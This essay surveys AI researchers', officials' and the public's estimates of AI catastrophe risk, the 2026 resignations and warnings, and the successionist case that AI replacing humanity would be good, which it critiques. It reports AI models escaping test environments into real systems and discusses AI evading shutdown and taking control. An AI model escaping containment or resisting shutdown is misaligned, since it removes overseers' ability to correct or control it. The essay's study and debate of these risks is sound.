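AI researchers' record of forecasting technical progress is not encouraging. In Grace's 2023 survey, their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the best mathematics journals. Less than three years after the survey, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

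In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by then. The Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the questions that had resolved by 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. It also found little connection between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so identifying the most accurate forecasters would not settle which p(doom) to adopt.

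Averaging many guesses can cancel out individual errors, and in other fields the average is often surprisingly accurate. But errors cancel only if some guesses are too high and others too low. If nearly everyone underestimates the speed of progress, the average will too.

The 2026 panel thought a catastrophe by 2100 was about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, mainly because society would have less time to adapt. If forecasters have underestimated how fast AI capabilities improve, then by their own reasoning their overall estimates of the danger were probably too low. Their misses don't show that powerful AI would turn on people or that people would fail to stop it, and nobody has a forecasting record on those questions.

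Grace makes a more modest case for listening to researchers. The surveys show that some people who work on AI take extinction seriously. For years people said that none did, which would have been a good reason for everyone else to relax if it had been true. The surveys are much stronger evidence against that claim than for any particular probability of extinction.

### How much risk is too much

A probability alone doesn't determine how to respond to a risk. *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, cites a precedent from 1942, when the physicist Arthur Compton had to consider whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. He later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. The AI researchers' median of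 5% is over 16,000 times that threshold.

For *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology asked American national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers, how likely an AI catastrophe was and how much risk they would accept. Most of them put the risk at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the unchecked development of powerful AI, supported the survey, which is a reason for some caution about how the questions framed the choice.

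Researchers have been less united about slowing AI development. In Grace's 2023 survey, about 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% said faster progress would, and 27% said the current speed would. In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten AI researchers said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

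These results suggest but don't establish a steady movement towards caution, though one may well be real given the past year in AI. The three surveys offered people different choices. Someone who likes the present pace could reject both developing AI "as quickly as possible" and slowing it down. The summit poll also shows how much a result can depend on who was invited. Confirming the trend would require putting the same question to similar samples.

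### Why people who know the subject disagree

One explanation is that many experts haven't looked at the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a central step in the argument that AI would take control. The experts least familiar with ideas like this were also the least worried. Even so, 78% of those surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

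Field suggests that explaining the concepts would help people take the risk more seriously. It might, but lack of concern could easily be the cause of the unfamiliarity, since someone who thinks the idea is silly has no reason to learn its vocabulary. An expert could also understand instrumental convergence without knowing the name. Ignorance can't fully explain why some experts are less concerned, because the researchers in Grace's survey who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else.

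Field also found that the experts fell into two broad camps, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they might not be able to control. Those who see a tool would naturally worry most about careless or malicious users, and similar concerns topped the UCL list. For those who see an agent, the main danger is the AI itself. Current chatbots can seem to support either view, because they follow instructions most of the time but occasionally do something alarming.

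In August and September 2025, Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Douglas and Krueger had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they weren't neutral about the subject. The Attack Surface, Field's newsletter, reports that 20 of the 25 ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, because AI could then improve faster than people's ability to oversee it.

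The researchers largely agreed that over the next few years AI would go from assisting programmers to doing more and more of the research itself. They disagreed about what would happen after that. People at the leading companies were more inclined to expect explosive progress, and academics were more sceptical. Company researchers see unreleased models and may know more, but they also work among people who believe in what they are building, and many have a financial stake in it. Twenty-five interviews can't establish whether the difference comes from better evidence or from these influences.

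Differences in timelines explained little of the disagreement about risk in the summit poll. People who expected powerful AI sooner did tend to see more risk, but the correlation was only 0.25, which means that timelines account for about 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in risk estimates.

In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Truong, Puranam and Koçak studied why guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form American interview show, disagree about AI. They used several language models to break the guests' reasoning into premises, and sorted these into definitions, facts, claims about cause and effect, and moral judgments. The guests hardly differed on morality. Their disagreement over existential risk was mainly about whether a complex system's behavior comes from its design or emerges in ways its designers can't foresee. Guests who take the first view think engineers will find and fix the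 faults, as they do with aircraft, while those who take the second expect surprises that no amount of care would prevent.

Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and people may play down unpopular values in front of a large audience. Those who would welcome being replaced are also an exception to the finding about morality. But the contrast between design and emergence fits this debate. It is close to how Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that developers grow an AI instead of crafting it, differ from LeCun, who wants to build the safeguards into the machine.

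In 2023 Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what evidence could settle the dispute over AI risk. They had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spend eight weeks reading, arguing and explaining one another's views. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, such as independent testers finding an AI that could copy itself and evade shutdown. Even the most informative event they identified would have closed only a small part of the gap between the groups.

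The groups were much closer when they forecast the next thousand years. The worried group gave roughly a 40% chance that AI would lead to a very bad outcome for humanity in that time, and the sceptics gave about 30%. Many of the sceptics seemed to doubt that people would stay in charge forever, but they thought that the world changes slowly, that extraordinary claims about the next few decades are usually wrong, and that humanity would have a long time to see the danger coming.

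## How seriously the warnings are taken

People can take a danger seriously by thinking it likely, by worrying about it or by acting on it, and they often do one of these without the others. A person's p(doom) measures only the first. One guest at the February 2026 summit thought permanent disempowerment quite likely but possibly not bad. Nervous flyers dread crashes they know are extremely rare. Offices hold fire drills every year, though hardly anyone expects a fire or worries about one.

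A company may or may not act on the warnings it issues. In September 2026 Anthropic was planning to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic and OpenAI each launched a new model that month, according to a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

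Public alarm had been growing since the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

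On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he fears the systems that companies may build over the next few years, but doesn't think today's systems are an immediate threat to civilization.

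Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He gave a personal estimate, not the company's, of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who also works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

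That same week Paul Christiano, who had argued with Soares over whether AI would spare people, joined the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These were not estimates of extinction, though he wrote that most people could die if such a loss happened. His figures imply that he expects the yearly risk to rise. If the world got through the first year, the chance over the following two would be about 11.5% (1 − 0.85/0.96), or nearly 6% a year.

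Alex Turner, whose theorems on power-seeking are part of the case for expecting an AI takeover, wrote in The Guardian on 14 September that the chance of a takeover was roughly one in three, without giving a time span. At a summit in India on 23 October, he gave the same odds that AI would kill humanity within ten years and said the outcome depended on what people do next. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* adds that he called the figure an intuitive judgment. He had left Google DeepMind earlier in the year, citing a Pentagon contract without limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

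In late September the non-profit Palisade Research released video statements by current and former AI company staff. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", but gave no time span. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind and is now chief scientist of the non-profit Resolution, also took part. In an essay for TIME on 3 October, he put the risk at about 50%.

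These numbers measure different things, so averaging them would be misleading. Christiano's 15% covers a much shorter period than Hubinger's 10%, but people could survive the takeover he describes. If he still thinks, as he did in 2023, that a takeover has about an even chance of killing billions, his figures imply a roughly 7.5% chance that AI kills billions of people within three years.

Turner's two statements are harder to reconcile. A takeover at any time ought to be more likely than one that kills everyone within ten years, unless he expects any takeover to come soon and be deadly. He may also have become more pessimistic between September and October. Or he may say "one in three" to express a strong fear, whatever the exact question. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN in August that anyone who gives such an estimate "is really just making a wild guess", as Axios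 reported.

### Whether to leave

Coxon urged other researchers to ask themselves whether to keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had once played down the danger, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue the work he loved. He had told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find solutions in time.

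Those who stay mostly argue that they can do more good inside. Marks says he works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes it will make the worst outcomes less likely. Christiano says he joined OpenAI's board partly because he doesn't believe the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He sits on the board's safety and security committee, which oversees safety practices across the company, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

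Readers of his statement disagreed about whether that would help. One pointed out that training a model or running it internally could pose an extinction-level threat before any release. Another, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, said that ties to the company had led safety researchers, himself included, to "behave in low-integrity ways". A third thought it reasonable for some people to give up speaking publicly in order to reason with powerful institutions, while others stay independent.

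The argument for staying is sound if a safety-minded employee changes what the company does and a less careful person would otherwise take the job. Outsiders can rarely check either condition. It's also the argument that someone who just wanted to keep an interesting, well-paid job would be most tempted to believe, as Bengio's confession suggests.

### Why Coxon's warning spread

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. A very similar warning that Jan Leike posted when he left OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, doubts that Coxon had a better argument and thinks the public was more ready to hear the warning, partly because American opinion had turned against data centers in February and March. Senators from both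 parties reacted within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more they hear it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. A true claim can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he is right. In *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz instead describes a "preference cascade", in which people already held a belief but kept quiet until others spoke. He thinks one was under way before Coxon resigned, and that the resignation greatly intensified it.

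Older polling partly supports Mowshowitz, at least on the public's views. In July 2023 YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the words of that year's one-sentence statement, and 70% agreed. Many people had therefore accepted the idea three years before Coxon's post, although agreeing with a poll statement takes little effort or courage.

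The warnings made Cal Newport angry at the companies. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he reads the posts by Hubinger and Marks as an admission that Anthropic is building what its own staff consider a weapon of mass destruction. Newport doesn't believe that agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own, yet he wants stronger action than some of the people who think extinction is likely. He thinks agents with hacking tools, few safety checks and days without supervision will do serious damage, and he wants companies to stop developing them. He also welcomed a call to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's products and suggested that Congress might act next.

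### What the public believes

Politico commissioned a poll within a week of Coxon's post. Public First, a London firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a report from the Anadolu news agency, gives the results:

| Answer | Share |
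|---|---|
| The risk is "almost certain" | 17% |
| The risk is "significant" | 20% |
| The risk is moderate | 26% |
| AI is "good enough", so pause development to reduce risks | 48% |
| Continue, because advanced AI could bring large benefits | 31% |
| AI leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity believe it | About half |
| Such warnings are marketing | 26% |

The first three rows add up to 63% who see at least a moderate risk. That figure can't be compared with the AI researchers' median of 5%, because the question set no deadline and a "moderate" risk has no fixed size. An aircraft engineer would call a 1% chance of a crash enormous, while a gambler would call a 1% chance of losing negligible.

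Only 48% chose a pause, so at least 15% of those polled saw a moderate risk or worse and still didn't choose one. They may have thought the benefits worth the risk, doubted that a pause would work, or wanted something short of a pause. A CBS News poll published on 18 September, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most people said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were more hopeful about scientific advances from AI.

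By early October the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago, had found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many gave the same importance to protecting workers, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

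These polls are good evidence that the fear has spread well beyond specialists. It also crosses party lines, since 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk of destruction. But all three polls took place during weeks of heavy news coverage, and none could measure how long the concern would last. They are weaker evidence about what people would give up, because respondents could call both human control and jobs "extremely important" without having to choose between them.

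### Why the order of worries looks different

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his biggest worry about AI was losing jobs, including his own. He described self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He might also think that AI could destroy humanity, but a poll that asked only for his biggest worry wouldn't show that.

Surveys that asked AI researchers how likely extinction is gave a different picture from one that asked for their greatest worry. People who have to name a single worry choose partly by how soon each danger would arrive, how easily they can picture it and whether they could do anything about it.

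The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 American national security professionals, made up of current and former officials, military officers and specialists, between 30 April and 15 July 2026, before the warnings of the autumn. A third expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Forty per cent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more by 2050. But when the same respondents ranked threats to national security, misuse of AI by adversaries came first, with 72% placing it in their top three, and automated disinformation came second.

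Their jobs help to explain that order. Someone who has spent 20 years watching hostile states will think first of what those states could do with AI, and has some idea how to respond. The wording matters too, because a program that nobody could delete would count as beyond human control even if it did little harm. The institute sought people with relevant experience, and 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the respondents weren't typical officials. Their answers show that some people with long government careers are concerned about losing control of AI, but not how common that concern is among their colleagues.

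The institute asked whether operators could regain control of a rogue AI used in cyber operations. No respondent was highly confident that they could, and 48% said it depended entirely on how people had set up the system.

### An hour with the argument

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took questions. The audience answered the same survey before and after the event, and Kestin and Soares (2026) published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

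Of roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question came from Grace's survey of AI researchers, but Kestin and Soares added the assumption that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This rules out people reacting, which is one of the main reasons to expect things to go well.

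Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. That is far above the researchers' 5%, but the added assumption raises the answers, and people who spend an evening on a book with that title aren't typical of the public. Afterwards the median was in the 60–80% range, but a median can move up a whole range when only a few people near the middle change their answers. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answers.

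Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to mean much. The newcomers may have learned something the experts already knew, or they may have had fewer objections ready for a practised speaker, but the study can't show which.

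Soares was the speaker and one of the two researchers, and there was no comparison group that heard a different talk. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, so the increase would be exaggerated if some of them left unconvinced. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers, even anonymously. The study suggests that an hour of argument can raise some people's estimates on the same evening. The researchers didn't ask them weeks later whether they still held those estimates or had done anything differently.

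### Believing it and carrying on

Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said in one of the Palisade videos that it was "anybody's guess" whether people would end up curing cancer, losing every job or "maybe all dead". OpenAI was one of the companies he was describing. Outside the industry, people who tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity also use chatbots for work and homework.

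The evidence suggests that Coxon, at least, means what he says, although some critics conclude that the insiders don't. He told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He still has shares in OpenAI, but his resignation accused both companies of irresponsibility, which is unlikely to raise their value. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) say in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that the dozens of people they had talked to inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened over several months. Fear expressed in private is harder to explain as marketing than a public statement is, although these people were still talking to journalists.

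In a post quoted by SiliconANGLE, the investor Azeem Azhar wrote that if Anthropic was honest about the risk, it should include it in the documents it must file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic planned to do so. But companies list every danger they can think of in such documents, partly because investors can sue over one they left out. Omitting the risk could have revealed that a company privately thought it was nonsense, but including it is only weak evidence that the company believes in it.

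The people involved most often blame competition. Marks says developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible rivals would get there first if they stopped. If so, someone can sincerely fear the technology and still build it. The July letter is some evidence for this, since its signatories asked for roughly what people who felt trapped in a race would want, which is a way to slow everyone down at once.

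But believing that one is in a race can also be convenient. Coxon told Axios that he sometimes saw "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing on. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate the extent to which this is purely a coordination problem, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". Both companies paused some work after the summer's break-outs, and in late September OpenAI held back a powerful new model. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

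Money and self-deception probably also play a part. In September, investors were reportedly ready to value Anthropic at close to $2 trillion, and many employees own shares. Nobody has measured how much this affects what they believe. Bengio's account of his own motivated reasoning is the most direct evidence, since he gained nothing by admitting it, but it is only one person's recollection of his own thinking.

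The people who use these numbers may also mean less by them than others assume. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* suggests that inside an AI company "10%" can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something without precedent. Outsiders hear it as they would a warning from Boeing's head of safety that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. If a researcher's 10% only means "I don't know, and it could be terrible", it's less surprising that they keep working on AI. This reading fits Hinton's remark about gut feelings and Turner's reuse of one figure for two events, but not Christiano, who gave different figures for different periods and took a job because of them.

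Using a chatbot doesn't show that an ordinary person thinks the danger is unreal. A student who gives hers up loses its help at once but reduces the chance of human extinction by almost nothing. Her vote is better evidence of what she believes, though a single vote also has little effect and she has to weigh AI against every other issue on the ballot.

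## The argument that replacement would be good

Some people in the AI industry would welcome losing the world to machines, which Coxon, Bengio and the others who raised the alarm in 2026 treated as a disaster. In September 2025 Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, told a symposium in New York that he wanted AI to be a tool that helps people flourish. The organizer, Daniel Faggella, told Carson he was "in probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Sigal Samuel, a journalist who attended, describes the exchange in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

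Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Some successionists would let people live on while AI decides the future, and others would accept a world with no people in it. Their reasons are also quite different, so an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

### Four reasons to welcome a successor

Moravec welcomed replacement out of something like a parent's pride. In his 1999 book *Robot*, he called future machines our "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". He wrote that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

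Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on training machines by trial and error, also thinks of AIs as children. He told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA, and that if people were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their extinction would be OK. Sutton also believes that succession is inevitable, but that is a separate claim, since something inevitable can still be bad.

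Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from the idea that matter which is good at capturing energy and copying itself tends to become more common. They see life, intelligence and capitalism as results of this tendency and want people to speed it up, which they call following the "will of the universe". They think intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach most of the universe's energy, which lies beyond the solar system, so the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

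Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing firm, wants people to build a "worthy successor". In a passage quoted by Sutner and Ajao of TechTarget, he defines it as something that surpasses the whole human race in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". He compares life to a torch that humanity carries for now, but that a better carrier could take across the galaxies. He expects people to "fade out" soon after such an AI arrives, and hopes they can do so gracefully.

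The philosopher Derek Shiller bases his argument on concern for future generations. His paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) proposes that once engineers can design artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, people should bring about their own extinction so that the Earth's resources can support those creatures. He calls this "the good and decent thing for us to do" but leaves open whether refusing would be wrong. He rules out force and suicide. Humanity would instead shrink with each generation, and the last people would have their artificial descendants for company. He finds it about as plausible that people should end all animal life too, because wild animals suffer so much.

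### Who agrees

Earlier in 2025, about 100 people attended another of Faggella's symposia, in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. WIRED reported that he wanted the guests to discuss a "posthuman transition", not AI that serves humanity forever. Samuel writes that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came to the New York event, as did people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told her it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text, so the human spirit would live on.

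Samuel concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view. Her reporting shows that it has reached influential people, but not how many of them hold it. Being in the room, as Carson was, doesn't mean someone agrees. She also points out that the investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints" and that Sam Altman told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me". But someone can want fast, unregulated AI development because they expect it to make people rich, without wanting people to disappear.

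The idea also has supporters outside the technology business. Martin Rees, an astronomer and former president of the Royal Society, sees humanity as a stepping stone to minds that will design their own successors. According to *If they're conscious, we should step aside*, Faggella's interview with him for The Trajectory, Rees thinks losing our species would be less tragic than wasting the chance to seed a far more diverse future. The title includes an important condition, that the new minds be conscious, which not all successionists require.

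### The case in four steps

The strongest argument for replacement combines parts of these views:

1. A mind's moral worth doesn't depend on its species.
2. Artificial minds could have as much worth as human minds, or more.
3. A future with more worth in it is better.
4. People should therefore accept such a future, even if it costs them their place or their existence.

The steps leave out Verdon's appeal to the universe because it is much weaker than the rest. Even if physics favors civilizations that use more energy, that doesn't make them good. A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* illustrated this with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients will feed younger living things. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that doesn't justify letting her die.

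Energy use is also a poor measure of worth. The Sun releases about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, but nobody thinks it is that much more valuable. Verdon could reply that he wants civilizations to turn energy into "utility", not just heat. That is more sensible, but physics doesn't determine what counts as utility. He would have to say what makes a future worth having, and he would then need something like the four steps.

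### Page's charge against Musk

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes this Business Insider account in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). The disagreement apparently ended their friendship.

Page was borrowing an argument about animals. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word "speciesism" famous in the 1970s by arguing that if a pig and a child feel the same pain, the pig's pain matters just as much. The same reasoning seems to hold for machines. If you found out that your oldest friend came from another planet and had silicon where you have neurons, you would still think her grief had mattered, as long as she really felt it.

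The claim that worth doesn't depend on species is strong, but it isn't enough to support Page's argument. Singer asks people to give equal weight to equal interests. Someone could give a digital being's pain full weight and still object to dying to give that being more room. Musk's remark about being pro-human doesn't show that he would ignore a machine's suffering.

The argument against speciesism also counts against successionists who rank minds by ability. A brilliant person's toothache doesn't matter more than anyone else's. If Faggella's successor deserves to rule because it is more capable, he has replaced a prejudice about species with one about ability. *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, an essay that Slashdot excerpted, accuses people like Page of believing a version of "might makes right".

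Successionists have a good argument that artificial minds could matter more than human ones. Most people think killing a human is worse than killing a mouse, and not only because they are human themselves. A human life contains friendships, plans and an understanding of what death means. If richer minds matter more, an artificial mind might be to us as we are to mice. It would be a remarkable coincidence if moral worth stopped rising exactly at our level.

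Many philosophers reply that any being above a certain threshold, able to reflect on its life and care about its future, has the same basic rights as any other, however much cleverer the other is. People already treat one another this way. Nobody thinks a genius may take a less intelligent person's organs. On this view, artificial minds could be our moral equals but would still have no right to replace us. The view is reasonable, though we might find it less so if we were just below the threshold.

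### A successor that feels nothing

A successor with all the ability Faggella hoped for might, within a thousand years, settle a million star systems, prove theorems that no human could follow, and compose extraordinarily complex music. But if it felt nothing, no one would enjoy the theorems or hear the music, and it would make no difference to the machine if all of it stopped.

If the minds that replaced us weren't conscious, most people would think the universe had lost nearly everything worthwhile. Bostrom compared such a future to a Disneyland with no children. Even people who value knowledge and beauty that nobody experiences would probably prefer a modest world full of people, and so would many successionists, including Faggella, who says he wants to pass on the flame of consciousness. Moral value therefore doesn't follow automatically from intelligence and the ability to survive, although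 the word "subsequently" in Faggella's definition implies that it does.

Jezos and bayeslord say there is no need to worry about such "zombie" minds because conscious ones would outcompete them, but they give little reason to believe this. Perhaps consciousness helped our ancestors survive, but that wouldn't make it necessary for every kind of mind, just as aircraft fly faster than birds without flapping their wings. Alexander worries that consciousness might accompany only a small fraction of the useful ways to process information. If so, competition could easily favor minds without it.

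Nobody knows whether present or future AIs feel anything, and Shiller accepts that it is "very reasonable" to think we could never find out. Someone who goes by expected value might still favor replacement. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the successors are conscious, and that if they are, their future would contain ten times as much value as ours. The expected value of replacement is then five times that of our own future, despite a 50% chance that everything of value is lost.

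But that calculation leaves out the option of waiting. If the future could last a billion years, another thousand years of research on consciousness would use up only a millionth of it. Raising the chance that the successors are conscious from 50% to 51% would increase the expected value of the future by 2%, about 20,000 times the fraction lost to the delay. A successionist who cared about the long-run total ought to be extremely patient. Waiting also makes sense because conscious successors might suffer, and a galaxy full of suffering would be worse than an empty one.

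The best reason for hurrying to create successors is that humanity might destroy itself first and leave nobody behind. The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça have proposed artificial successors as insurance against this. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (Erler, 2024), a commentary on their proposal, raises the concern that it could make people too quick to accept extinction instead of working to prevent it. The insurance argument also justifies only the creation of successors that could take over if people died out, not the removal of people who are still alive.

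### Better lives for whoever comes next

Shiller's argument for preferring the better future begins with a puzzle about climate change. Suppose a policy of burning more coal makes people slightly richer today but makes life much worse in 2200. The policy also affects where people live and work, and so which couples meet and which children they have. Almost everyone alive in 2200 would never have been born under a cleaner policy. If their lives are still worth living, the coal hasn't made any of them worse off.

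Nearly everyone thinks burning the coal would still be wrong. Shiller infers that we ought to care how well future generations live, whoever they turn out to be. If it is wrong to make them much worse off for a small gain to ourselves, he sees no good reason to deny that we should make them much better off by making a small sacrifice. He points out that this reasoning doesn't require future generations to be human.

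He assumes that engineers will be able to give artificial minds everything that matters in ours, including love and the appreciation of beauty, while leaving out ageing, cruelty and irrational bias. Artificial creatures might also need fewer resources. Humanity uses 20 terawatts of power, or roughly 2,400 watts per person. If an artificial person needed only 100 watts, the same power could support 24 of them in place of each human. If their lives were also twice as good, there would be 48 times as much well-being, assuming well-being can be added up.

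Shiller agrees that struggle and imperfection can give human lives depth, but thinks it very unlikely that evolution gave us the right amount of misery. If some hardship makes a life better, engineers could include it in the lives of artificial creatures. He doubts that medicine could improve human beings as much, because our bodies weren't designed for easy repair and we would still need farmland. He answers those who value humanity for the variety it adds to the world by saying that artificial creatures could be far more varied. If the species itself has value, he says, people could keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities.

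Shiller's assumption about vices looks weaker than it did in 2017. Betley's experiment with insecure code showed that today's developers can't choose a model's traits one by one. Future engineers may be able to, but until then Shiller's argument doesn't support replacing anyone, because it applies only if the new lives would be much better.

It is also doubtful that extinction would be a small loss. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) questions the idea that people should become posthuman because posthumans would be better off. Part of the difficulty is that the benefit may go to someone else. If a stranger moves into my house and enjoys it more than I did, total happiness may rise, but I haven't gained any of it. People who want grandchildren, or who hope somebody will still speak their language in 500 years, would also lose something they care about a great deal.

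Samuel makes a deeper objection, that value is "always value to someone" and no cosmic vantage point exists from which a superior species could be worth more than we are. She is right that "more valuable" needs an explanation, which successionists often don't give. But the successors might be someone too, and if so, their lives would be valuable to them. Her point undermines the claim that they would be better from the universe's point of view, but it doesn't settle how much people should give up for others. People already have to decide that when they pay taxes for strangers or restrict fishing for the sake of people not yet born.

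A simpler reply grants Shiller nearly everything. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Bostrom considered a future in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. For someone who wants as much well-being as possible, this is almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. It could also be wonderful for humans, since a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output is nearly two billion times as much power as humanity uses today.

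So in a large future, the case for creating better minds gives little reason to get rid of people. Someone who would take the last 0.01% as well must think that any gain in well-being, however small, justifies any sacrifice by those already here, and few people believe that once they see what it involves. Shiller was writing about the Earth, where space and energy are scarcer and people and machines really would conflict, but a civilization able to build his creatures could probably put most of them somewhere else.

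### The willing and the unwilling

Imagine an island of 1,000 people. Visitors arrive who are kinder and happier than the islanders and have no home of their own. They propose that the islanders keep their houses and live in comfort for the rest of their lives, but have no more children and let the visitors' families inherit the island. After years of honest discussion, every islander agrees.

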